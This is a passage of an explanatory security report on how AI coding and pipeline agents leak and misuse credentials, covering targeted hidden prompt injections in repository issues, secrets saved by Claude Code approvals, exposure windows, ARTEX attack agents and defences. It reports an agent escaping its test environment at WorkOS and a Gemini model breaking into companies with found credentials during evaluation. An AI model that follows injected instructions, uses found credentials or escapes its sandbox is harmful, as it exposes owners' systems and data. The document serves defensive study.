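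The rate of one in 3.3 million is also a poor estimate of the risk to a project that runs an agent, because most of the items in the total belong to repositories without one. The attackers picked their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named details that appear only in the project's workflow. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic, including four against Gemini CLI.

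Some of these attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers commonly use to prove an exploit worked, and the accounts were typically several years old. Nakibly and Babo still counted them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

The true number of attempts is higher than 43. The study leaves out visible instructions, so it would not have counted an injection in an issue title like the one Khan demonstrated against Cline. It also leaves out configuration files, and its archive holds only a small share of recent comments. The two models that screened the hidden text may have discarded some attacks before a person saw them.

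Attacks also stay online after the first agent has read them. When the researchers checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text unchanged. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

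## Secrets that agents leak without an attacker

An agent can also expose a credential when nobody is trying to steal it. Suppose a developer pastes a database password into a chat so the agent can find out why an update keeps failing. The agent puts the password into a command, and the error message includes it. Before finishing, the agent writes a note for the next session explaining how to connect to the database. The password is now in several files on the developer's machine, and if one of them ends up in a public repository, anyone can read the password.

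### The five-stage chain

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the path from a secret's first appearance to the final harm into five stages. (The "tokens" in the title are the pieces of text that a language model processes.) They work for Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault that they also tested. Their descriptions show how little of the chain depends on an attacker:

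| Stage | What happens | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A secret enters a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration | No |
| Propagation | The agent's context, conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate it | No |
| Trigger | Something prompts the agent to disclose or misuse the secret | No, because an ordinary model error can do it as well as prompt injection |
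| Execution | The token's permissions allow a harmful action | No, because the agent may take the action by mistake |
| Persistence | A long-lived token keeps working outside the agent | Only to copy the token and use it |

The first two stages can be enough to expose a secret. If the agent saves a password in a file and the file goes into a public repository, an attacker who finds the file can read the password without any separate trigger.

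An agent can leak a secret that no developer gave it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that reads much of a company's code is therefore likely to come across some.

A post on the blog Rentier Digital lists ways a secret gets into Claude Code's plain-text session records. The user may paste it into a prompt, or the agent may read it from a file, write it into a new one or repeat it in a reply. Radware's *The New .env* found credentials in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, whose contents enter the model's context in every session.

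Ordinary software copies secrets too. GitGuardian's article in The Hacker News reports that on machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, each working secret appeared in eight places on average, including command histories and build output. Agents add more places where secrets are stored, and they may later read those files and copy the secrets again.

In a pipeline, many of these copies disappear when GitHub discards the runner. A copy survives if the agent puts it in a comment, commit or uploaded file, or if it appears in the job's log. The AI provider may also keep a record of the conversation.

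### Saved approvals in Claude Code

The largest study of such leaks concerns the command approvals that Claude Code saves. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. The rule may be a pattern that covers a group of commands, or one exact command, including any password in it.

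Users often approve these commands without reading them closely. A developer on the site ironPeak describes glancing at each command for half a second before allowing it. The developer later noticed that a commit included the settings file and its secrets.

Claude Code tries to prevent this by adding the file to a list of files that Git ignores for that user on that computer. The security company Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, points out that the list doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already committed.

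In early November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that 1,122 of the copies, about 1.1%, held at least one secret. Apiiro also looked at older versions of the file, at a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and at saved conversations with agents. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories:

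| Where the secrets were | Secrets | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 | 1,105 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 | 509 |
| Shared settings files and saved conversations | 426 | No separate count |
| Total | 2,539 | 1,994 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 further secrets outside the current files, and subtracting the 734 from that total gives the figure of 426.

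The two repository counts, 1,105 and 1,994, therefore measure different things. Cybernews describes the 1,105 as the repositories with exposed secrets, and The Hacker News describes them as the ones the researchers traced. Both descriptions are consistent with the 1,122 current files, because one repository can hold several copies. The other 889 repositories had secrets only in the other places that Apiiro searched.

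In 539 of the 1,105 repositories (49%), a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers from this that Claude often commits the file itself. That is plausible, but a co-author line doesn't show whether the agent chose the file or the user asked it to commit everything in the folder. It also doesn't show that the commit added the secret.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued instead that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who committed the files.

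Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, although one company it notified confirmed that its key was still valid. More than a third of the secrets in current files were credentials for direct database access. Only 42 were tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, and 23 were AWS keys, so most of these leaks don't give direct access to a pipeline. A leak that does can still be serious, since the wfx-loot attacker entered projects through contributors' tokens.

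GitGuardian's count is much higher, at 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects. It covers everything that users uploaded in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, whether or not it is still online. Of these credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen by 92% by October, before Apiiro published its study. GitGuardian doesn't know why it fell. A software change would explain such a steep fall more easily than a change in users' habits, but Anthropic has not confirmed making one.

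The same file also leaks outside GitHub. The security company Lakera found the file in 428 of the about 46,500 npm packages it checked, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33 contained credentials. Telling Git to ignore a file doesn't necessarily keep it out of a package, because npm has its own rules for which files to include.

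### Why scanners miss passwords in commands

Scanners find many leaked tokens by their format. GitLab's personal access tokens, for example, start with "glpat-", a prefix that appears almost nowhere else, so a scanner can search millions of files for it with few false alarms. Scanners can also look for long strings of random characters, which rarely occur in ordinary text.

A scanner may not recognize a password that a person chose. In a command that connects to a database, for example, the password can be an ordinary word after the username, and the scanner can identify it as a secret only by interpreting the command. A rule that flagged every word in that position would also flag the harmless placeholders in documentation and test files.

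Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Together they flagged 907 files, or 81%, leaving 215 undetected. A flagged file may still contain a second secret that the scanner missed.

The real miss rate is probably higher. Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if an AI reviewer agreed that it was one and it either matched a known format or appeared next to a public server's address. Most passwords for a company's internal servers would have failed that test, and scanners are also likely to miss them.

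The problem is older than coding agents. GitGuardian (2025) reported that passwords and other secrets without a standard pattern made up more than half of the leaks it detected in 2024. Agents make the problem worse by saving whole commands, which people used to type once and leave in a private history file.

Screenshots are even harder to check with a scanner that reads only text. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had posted images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations.

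### Do agents cause more leaks?

GitGuardian (2026) found that about 3.2% of the public GitHub commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, roughly twice the baseline of about 1.5% for all public commits. The two groups of commits may differ in ways other than the use of Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent doubles the risk.

Developers who use Claude Code may be less experienced than those who don't. In 2025, 54% of GitHub's active developers made their first public commit, and GitGuardian suggests that less experienced developers may ignore an assistant's warnings or tell it to include a secret. Suppose newcomers leak a secret in 4% of their commits and experienced developers in 1%, with or without an agent. If newcomers make one-sixth of all commits, the overall rate is 1.5%. If they make 73% of the commits with Claude Code, the rate there is 3.2%.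 In this invented example, the rate is roughly twice as high with Claude Code even though the agent has no effect.

Commit size may matter as much, because a longer commit has more places for a secret. If every 100 lines have a 1.5% chance of containing one, a commit of 215 lines has a 3.2% chance (1 − 0.985^2.15). Agents can write a lot of code quickly, so their commits could easily be twice as long as the average. The agent would then leak no more per line than a person does, but a project that accepted more code would still leak more secrets.

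The projects may also differ. A new application that connects to a database and several AI services needs more keys than a correction to a manual does. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Developers who build on those services may be more likely to use a coding agent.

GitGuardian's figure covers only commits that name Claude Code as co-author, and users can remove that line. If experienced developers remove it more often than beginners do, the figure will overrepresent beginners' commits.

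A person approves many of these commits before they become public, so the leaks are partly human mistakes. The agent can still contribute, for example by proposing a commit that contains a key, which the user then accepts without looking. Some agents also warn about secrets, so a careful user might leak fewer of them with an agent than without one.

A better test than GitGuardian's comparison would give developers the same tasks, let a randomly chosen half use an agent, and count the secrets leaked per task. Comparing the same developers' commits before and after they adopted an agent, which GitGuardian also did not do, would be cheaper and would remove some of the differences between users.

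The saved approvals are stronger evidence of a causal effect because Claude Code itself writes the command into the project's folder. But they account for only a small part of the problem. GitGuardian's 31,088 credentials accumulated over 22 months, while it detected 28.6 million new secrets of all kinds on public GitHub in 2025 alone.

The doubling that GitGuardian found also can't serve as an estimate for pipelines. GitGuardian compared commits made with an assistant to all public commits, and a fixed labelling script makes no commits. The finding therefore doesn't support the earlier example's assumption that replacing a script with an agent doubles the chance of theft, although the ratios happen to match.

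### Secrets in tool-server configuration

Some leaks come from setting up an agent. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The agent's software uses a configuration file to start each server, and that file often includes the credential the server needs. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

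GitGuardian partly blames the documentation, since many setup guides tell developers to paste credentials straight into the file. Developers made the same mistake with configuration files long before agents existed. The most common working secrets were Google API keys (19.2%) and PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), which can contain the database password. The count is a total, not a rate, so it doesn't show whether these files leak more often than other configuration files.

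### How leaks from fixed automation differ

Fixed automation leaks secrets mainly through logs and stored configuration. A script may print all its settings when it fails, or a maintainer may write a password into a file that the build uses. The build can then copy that file into a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. GitGuardian found secrets in 18% of the Docker images it scanned. An image stores the result of each build step as a separate layer, so a secret added in one step can remain after a later step deletes it.

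A job that runs an agent can leak secrets through its logs and configuration, like any other job, and the agent can leak them as well. GitHub masks secrets in the logs but not in comments or files that the agent writes, as Aikido's test with Gemini CLI showed.

Leaks from scripts are also easier to find and fix than leaks from agents. A script that prints a token usually does so every time it reaches the same command, and a maintainer can remove that command. An agent may print the token in one run and not in the next fifty. If it prints the token in 1% of runs, a team that tests it 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no leak (0.99⁵⁰). On a project that runs it 1,000 times a month, the agent would leak the token about ten times a month.

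## How long leaks go undetected and unrevoked

A token that an agent prints in one run out of a hundred may sit in a log for months before anyone notices it. The harm it can do depends partly on three delays:

- from the leak to its detection, when somebody who can revoke the token learns of the leak
- from detection to revocation
- from revocation to the removal of any other access that an attacker created in the meantime

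An outsider who finds a leak still has to reach the owner. Wiz examined 50 AI companies in 2025 and found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). Wiz tried to tell all the affected companies, but in half the cases its message didn't get through or it got no reply.

### Calculating the exposure window

The first two delays and the token's expiry time determine the exposure window:

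**Exposure window = the shorter of (time to expiry) and (time to detection + time to revocation)**

Suppose two tokens leak as soon as they are issued. One expires after an hour and the other never expires. An attacker finds each token after five minutes, while its owner would need 30 days to notice the leak and two more to revoke the token.

| Token | Time to expiry | Detection plus revocation | Exposure window | Time left for the attacker |
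|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour | 1 hour | 32 days | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| Permanent | Never | 32 days | 32 days | 5 minutes less than 32 days |

The attacker can use the permanent token for about 840 times as long as the short-lived one, but 55 minutes may be enough. If the attacker finds the tokens after two hours, the short-lived token no longer works, while the permanent one will work for almost 32 more days.

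In this example, faster detection shortens the window only for the permanent token. If the owner noticed the leak after one day instead of 30, that window would shrink from 32 days to three. The other token's window would still be an hour, because few teams can detect a leak and revoke the token faster than that.

The formula leaves out the third delay. If the attacker uses the 55 minutes to create a permanent key and the owner finds that key 20 days later, a token with a one-hour exposure window has given the attacker 20 days of access.

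### Secrets that still work years later

GitGuardian checks whether secrets in public GitHub commits work, and later retests the ones that did. In January 2026, GitGuardian found that most of them still worked:

| Year of the leak | Share that still worked |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Of the secrets leaked in 2025, 23% had stopped working after an average of about six months in public, assuming the leaks were spread evenly over the year. If 23% of the remaining secrets stopped working every six months, only about 16% of those from 2022 would still have worked after three and a half years (0.77⁷). The actual share was four times as high, so owners seem to revoke a leaked secret early or not at all.

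"Not at all" is a slight exaggeration. When GitGuardian tested the same 2022 secrets a year earlier, nearly 70% still worked, so roughly one in twelve of those stopped working during 2025. Some may have failed because a customer closed an account or a service shut down, without anyone responding to the leak.

Many of the owners probably knew their secrets had leaked. When GitGuardian detects a secret in a public commit, it automatically emails the commit's author, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. Some will have gone to old addresses or unread inboxes, but missed alerts can't explain most of the delay in revocation.

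GitGuardian says teams don't revoke leaked credentials because they are afraid of breaking something. The same credential may be in a build system, several repositories, a container image and a supplier's settings, and revoking it stops every program that still uses it. On the day of the leak, the developer responsible probably remembers where the credential is used. A year later that person may have left, which makes revocation riskier and could explain why the rate falls so quickly.

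GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and doesn't say how many secrets it retested. Secrets that their owners revoked before GitGuardian's first check never counted as valid, so the sample omits some of the fastest responses. It also omits most ordinary passwords because GitGuardian can't test them automatically. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, for example because they open only a test system, and the owners of those secrets may have had good reason to ignore the alert.

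Public commits also differ from pipelines. Shai-Hulud 2 mostly infected runners, and at least 3,760 of the unique secrets it took (11%) still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. This share isn't comparable with the much higher 64%, because the malware also collected secrets that had never been confirmed as valid, some of which may have been temporary tokens that expired when the job ended.

### Credentials on public websites

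*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found similar delays for credentials exposed on websites. The university researchers searched about 10 million websites for credentials in the files that a visitor's browser downloads. They used a September 2025 crawl from HTTP Archive, a public record of what websites load, and asked 14 service providers whether the credentials worked. Of about two million possible credentials, 1,748 worked.

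Most of the leaked credentials were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles, which build tools create by combining many scripts into one. A credential can enter a bundle during the build without appearing in the source code, so a team that scans only its repository can miss it.

The researchers then looked for the same credentials in crawls going back up to five years. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months, with a standard deviation of 14 months and a maximum of 60 months, so a minority of very old leaks raised the average and a typical leak was probably less than a year old.

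The average is biased upward because the study included only credentials that still worked in September 2025, leaving out those that owners had already revoked, and because a single crawl is more likely to find a long exposure than a brief one. It is also biased downward because the exposures had not ended when the researchers measured them. The average measures how long credentials were visible, whereas GitGuardian's percentages measure the share that still worked.

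The study's follow-up is more useful for separating detection from revocation. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected sites and reached 1,727 of them. They then checked daily for two weeks, and once more after almost six months:

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

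(The rows start at different totals, probably because some providers blocked the researchers' checks.)

After two weeks, the sites had removed half of the credentials but revoked only about 26%. Removing a credential from a page doesn't make it safe, because search engines, archives or attackers may have copies. After 172 days, 56% of the credentials still worked. More of them were on the websites than after two weeks, and the researchers think developers had accidentally republished them.

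Revocation rates varied greatly by provider. Within two weeks, owners revoked 55% of the AWS credentials but only one Telegram credential. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removing a credential was enough, that some credentials were harmless, and that others were used in too many places to replace easily.

Owners can also misjudge what a credential permits. One exposed GitHub token belonged to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer knew about the exposure but believed the token could only read public repositories. After checking, the developer found that it gave full access and revoked it. Together, the study's 119 working GitHub tokens could write to 9,720 repositories, and one alone reached 3,496.

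### How quickly attackers use a leak

Attackers can act in minutes. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. It appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the credentials a program uses to sign in to a company's cloud account as itself. Agents then used these secrets to act inside the companies. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that in one of Microsoft's cases, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes.

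The data came from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, so the theft could give the attacker further credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by a GitGuardian author, adds that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface, and that it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

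The sponsored article says the agent in this case was part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the activity only to an AI agent. The five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out.

The five minutes began when the agent started searching, and the secret may have been public for months by then. The case therefore doesn't support the sponsored article's claim that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. It shows that an attacker who starts looking can finish before most teams would read an alert. How soon attackers find a new leak depends on how often they search, which can't be determined from this case.

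GitGuardian tested how well an agent could find credentials, using a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated secret scanner. It hid nine credentials in a simulated repository, some of them in old versions of files. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine, and it began looking within 13 seconds even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One that it found was an AWS key that had been added in one commit and deleted in the next. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only discovery.

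An agent can also use a leaked credential when nobody meant to attack the credential's owner. According to the SC Media commentary *Gemini hacked three companies*, a Gemini model broke into three real companies in May 2026 while the testing company Irregular was evaluating it. In two cases, the model found a working credential in a public repository and signed in with it.

These attackers make the first few minutes of the exposure window dangerous, and the retests show that the window often lasts years. Faster attacks reduce the protection a one-hour token gives, but they matter less for a token that has worked for four years, because a slow attacker would also have had time to use it.

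### Tokens missed during revocation

A team that detects a theft quickly can still leave one token active. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected malicious activity on 11 May 2026, the day the infected TanStack packages came out. Its chief information security officer, Joe McManus, said the company quickly rotated a significant number of GitHub workflow tokens, according to Help Net Security. It missed one, and the attackers used that token to get into Grafana's repositories and steal its code.

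A later review found that the attackers had compromised a workflow that Grafana had judged unaffected. The company had detected the attack quickly but misjudged its extent, so the token it missed remained exposed.

Cline's deletion of the wrong npm token had the same effect. In both cases, the staff believed they had finished, so they had no reason to keep looking. Testing the old tokens after rotation can catch a mistake like Cline's, because a revoked token should fail. The test would have helped Grafana only if it had included tokens from workflows the company thought were safe.

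Microsoft may have had a similar failure. In May 2026, attackers used secrets stolen from its GitHub workflows to publish malicious packages on PyPI. Based on this attack and a later one, outside researchers believe that Microsoft never rotated those secrets and that the same attackers reused them against 73 of its repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

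The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 shows what can happen when nobody revokes a stolen token. The security company Palo Alto Networks traced it to SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java programs. In December 2024, an attacker used a pull request to steal a personal access token from one of the project's workflows, which ran on `pull_request_target`. The token still worked about three months later, when the attacker used it to get into SpotBugs' main repository and steal another maintainer's token. That second token also gave access to the reviewdog project, and from there the attack spread to tj-actions.

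If the token had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to carry out the next step immediately, in December. The long delay also made the attack harder to trace, because an investigator looking at the events of March would have found a valid token and no recent theft.

### Access that remains after revocation

Some attackers use a stolen credential to create lasting access, as the wfx-loot script tried to do. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's later analysis of ARTEX, describes attackers who gained privileged access in less than three hours. They added new credentials to an application and gave it the global administrator role, which controls a company's whole Microsoft cloud directory. Revoking the secret they started with would not have undone either change.

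Neither the retests nor *Keys on Doormats* measures this delay, because both stop tracking a leak once the original credential no longer works. A leak that counts as fixed in those studies could still give an attacker access. The 36% of secrets from 2022 that had stopped working by 2026 is therefore an upper limit on the share of leaks that were fully closed.

How long it takes to remove the extra access depends on the victim's logs, because someone has to search them for the whole exposure window. That window is an hour for a one-hour token, but it may be four years for a token that leaked in 2022, and the victim may have deleted the older logs.

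### Detecting misuse by agents

An agent's misuse of a token is plausibly harder to notice than a script's, but there is little direct evidence for this. No study discussed here compares how long the two take to detect.

Misuse of an agent's credentials can go undetected partly because the agent's normal behaviour varies. A labelling script makes the same few requests every time, so a request to read another repository is an obvious anomaly. A triage agent may read different files and run different searches for every issue, so there is no fixed baseline for comparison. Suppose a job runs 1,000 times a month, an attacker manipulates one run, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever a run does something new. If 0.1% of the script's ordinary runs do something new, the team gets about one false alarm a month. If 5% of the agent's ordinary runs do, the team gets about 50 and may stop reading the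 alarms, which makes it more likely to miss the manipulated run.

A monitor can instead check the agent's actions against its task. An agent that labels issues has no reason to request a cloud key, however much its searches vary. At PocketOS, deleting a storage volume was clearly abnormal for a token meant for managing web domains. This works less well when the task is broad. In GitLost, the agent had deliberately been given access to other repositories, so reading a private file could have been part of its normal work.

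Another reason is that the agent acts under a legitimate identity. According to Infobae, Microsoft warns in the documentation for Entra, its sign-in service, that someone with an application's secret can blend in with the application's usual operations. Help Net Security notes that a valid credential doesn't set off alarms for failed logins. A thief who uses a stolen token elsewhere at least connects from an unfamiliar address, but with misuse in place, the requests come from the usual runner under the usual identity.

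This difficulty also arises with fixed automation. The malicious TanStack packages, for example, came from the project's real release job. But an agent can be misused even without any foreign code on the runner, in which case a malware scanner would find nothing.

An agent's logs may partly make up for this. A script's log usually contains whatever its commands print. An agent's software can also record the text the model received, each tool it called and the result, so an investigator may be able to find the comment that led to a harmful action. These records help most after detection, when a team has to work out which tokens an attacker could have reached. Grafana made a mistake at this step, although nothing suggests that an agent was involved.

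These records help only if the project stores them where an attacker can't delete them. Like the session records described earlier, they can also leak secrets.

The available evidence concerns attackers' agents and suggests they are easy to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX's bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. In one campaign, a group produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future ones may be quieter.

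An agent's conspicuous activity helps defenders only if someone responds in time. WorkOS, which provides sign-in software for developers, had a breach when a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and copied customer data from an internal application. The company acknowledged being slow to detect the agent's unauthorised requests. In the five-minute Key Vault case, even a prompt response to the first failed request might have come too late, because the agent corrected its mistake in half a minute.

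We also can't learn much about a hijacked pipeline agent from the findings about ARTEX. ARTEX is noisy because it tries many ways into systems it doesn't have access to, whereas a triage agent already has access and may need only to open one file and post one comment.

Decoy credentials don't require a baseline. A team plants a token that grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. No legitimate job needs the decoy, so almost any use of it is worth investigating, whether the user is a thief, a manipulated agent or an agent that picked up a stray token, as the one at PocketOS did. @IT reports that Microsoft recommends decoys against ARTEX and found that they detect it accurately. But a decoy can't reveal an attacker who uses only the agent's real token.

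## Ways to reduce the damage

A decoy can alert a team to an attack, but it doesn't limit what an attacker does with a real token. Measures that limit the damage change one of four things:

- the token's scope, so that it permits less
- its lifetime, so that a copy soon stops working
- the agent's access to the credential, so that it has less to leak
- the agent's freedom to act, so that a manipulated agent can do less with the access it has

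In the hypothetical triage agent example, narrowing the token's scope reduced the expected loss more than going back to a script did. A narrower scope reduces the damage whether the token is stolen or misused without being stolen, so it is a sensible first step.

### Fine-grained tokens

The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe needed only a fine-grained token with read access to one repository to summarise that repository's issues. Such a token would also have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after may involve another repository. People who don't want to create a token for every task will create one that covers them all.

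Pipelines have less of this problem because a workflow usually has one task. Maintainers can list a job's permissions in the workflow file, an option GitHub added in 2021, as Houwing notes. GitHub says its Copilot command-line agent can now run in a pipeline with the job's own token, which removes one reason for storing a personal access token.

npm offers similar limits. GitHub's *General availability of granular access token on npm* (2023) explains that a maintainer can restrict a token to certain packages, to reading or writing, and to a range of network addresses. The address limit makes a stolen token useless to a thief who connects from elsewhere. It doesn't prevent misuse in place, because those requests come from the usual runner, and it is practical only for runners with predictable addresses.

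A token's scope can't be narrower than its provider allows. Cline published its test and production releases under the same npm package name, so a token restricted to that package could still have published both.

Even a well-scoped credential is at risk if every workflow in a repository can receive it. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) announced scoped secrets, which maintainers could tie to particular branches, workflows or reusable components. A job outside those limits would not receive the secret. GitHub also planned to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets.

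Scoped secrets would probably have stopped the Gheist attackers, who planted new workflows on new branches. Scoped secrets would do less against wfx-loot, which hid its stealer partly in shell scripts that existing workflows ran. GitHub aimed to make the feature generally available by about late September. GitHub's later summary of changes shipped up to July doesn't include it, so a team should check that its account has scoped secrets before relying on them.

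### Short-lived tokens and trusted publishing

Trusted publishing replaces a stored publishing token with the OpenID Connect exchange described earlier. On npm it works roughly like this:

1. A maintainer registers the repository and workflow file that may publish the package.
2. The release job asks GitHub for a signed identity token. The workflow file has to give the job permission to do this.
3. The publishing tool sends the identity token to npm, which checks it against the registration.
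4. If they match, npm issues a credential for the upload that soon expires.

A cloud provider uses the same kind of exchange but returns a temporary session with the permissions of a chosen role. That role may permit far more than publishing a package, so its scope still matters.

The exchange works well against attackers who find a token after the job has ended. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer vision library, on PyPI. As Houwing recounts, the project's own release workflow built two of them from an altered cache, and the attackers uploaded the other two with an unrevoked PyPI token. Without a long-lived token, the attackers could not have uploaded the second pair this way, but the release workflow would still have published the first pair.

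An attacker inside the job can use a short-lived token before it expires, as the TanStack attack showed. In Security Boulevard's (2026) timeline, the first malicious upload came less than five minutes after the release job loaded the altered packages, so even a ten-minute lifetime would not have prevented it. *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), notes that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. npm therefore had no reason to reject the uploads.

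Permission to request a publishing token applies to the whole job, so malicious code in any step can request one. Maintainers can reduce this risk by building the package in one job, publishing it in another, and letting only the publishing job request a token. A malicious dependency in the build job then can't publish by itself, but it can still alter the files that the publishing job uploads.

TanStack's jobs were connected through a shared cache. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing cache entries that other workflows use, which closes that route.

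### Current rules for stored tokens

npm, which GitHub owns, is gradually restricting the stored tokens that trusted publishing replaces. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) limited tokens with write access to 90 days. New ones also require a second login factor unless the maintainer turns this off, which an unattended job needs. In December 2025 npm revoked all tokens of its older "classic" type, and a login from a developer's command line now lasts two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

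A thief who stole an npm token that bypasses two-factor authentication could once use it to gain lasting access by creating more tokens or adding a maintainer. GitHub blocked both actions on 31 July (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). These tokens can still publish packages directly, but in January 2027 GitHub plans to limit them to reading private packages and submitting releases for a maintainer's approval.

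The 90-day limit helps with tokens that people forget for years, but it is less useful against an attacker who is already looking for them. Someone used Cline's overlooked token eight days after the company began rotating its credentials, well within a 90-day lifetime.

GitHub has also made its own tokens easier to revoke. Since March 2026, its revocation service has accepted app tokens as well as personal access tokens, so someone who finds a leaked one can have it revoked without waiting for the owner to respond. Jobs that depend on the token will then fail, and the owner may not know why.

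### Credential brokers

An agent can access even a short-lived token if it is stored on the same machine. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credential for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential and forwards the request to the service. The agent receives only the service's reply.

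GitHub uses this design in Agentic Workflows. A proxy holds the key for the AI provider, and a separate container holds the GitHub token, so an agent that prints its environment variables can't reveal either one. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, because a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and much of the repository.

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. Code running in the vault's sandbox receives the names of connections but not their credentials. The vault adds a connection's credential only to requests sent to the web address registered for that connection. The researchers ran test code once with a connection to GitHub and once with one to FRED, an economic data service.

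The code looked for credentials in environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in a request it had prepared for GitHub. It also tried to get cloud credentials from two internal addresses. It then contacted three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong destination. It found no credentials, but an authenticated request to GitHub succeeded. That success makes the result easier to interpret, because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

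All 16 probes had the security outcome the researchers had specified beforehand. The FRED connection didn't work because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The researchers counted this failure separately because it didn't expose the key.

This was a small test by the product's vendor. Kenney and colleagues say that 16 chosen probes can't support an estimate of how often the vault would fail. They also didn't test redirects, renewal of login tokens or an attack on a registered destination.

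The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is the product of likelihood and impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Agent's code finds a credential on the machine | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection through content the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
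| Connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The scores are judgements by people with an interest in the product, but even they barely reduced the risk score for excessive permissions. The vault hides a credential without changing what it permits. The lower score for prompt injection may understate the risk, because the agent can still follow an attacker's instructions.

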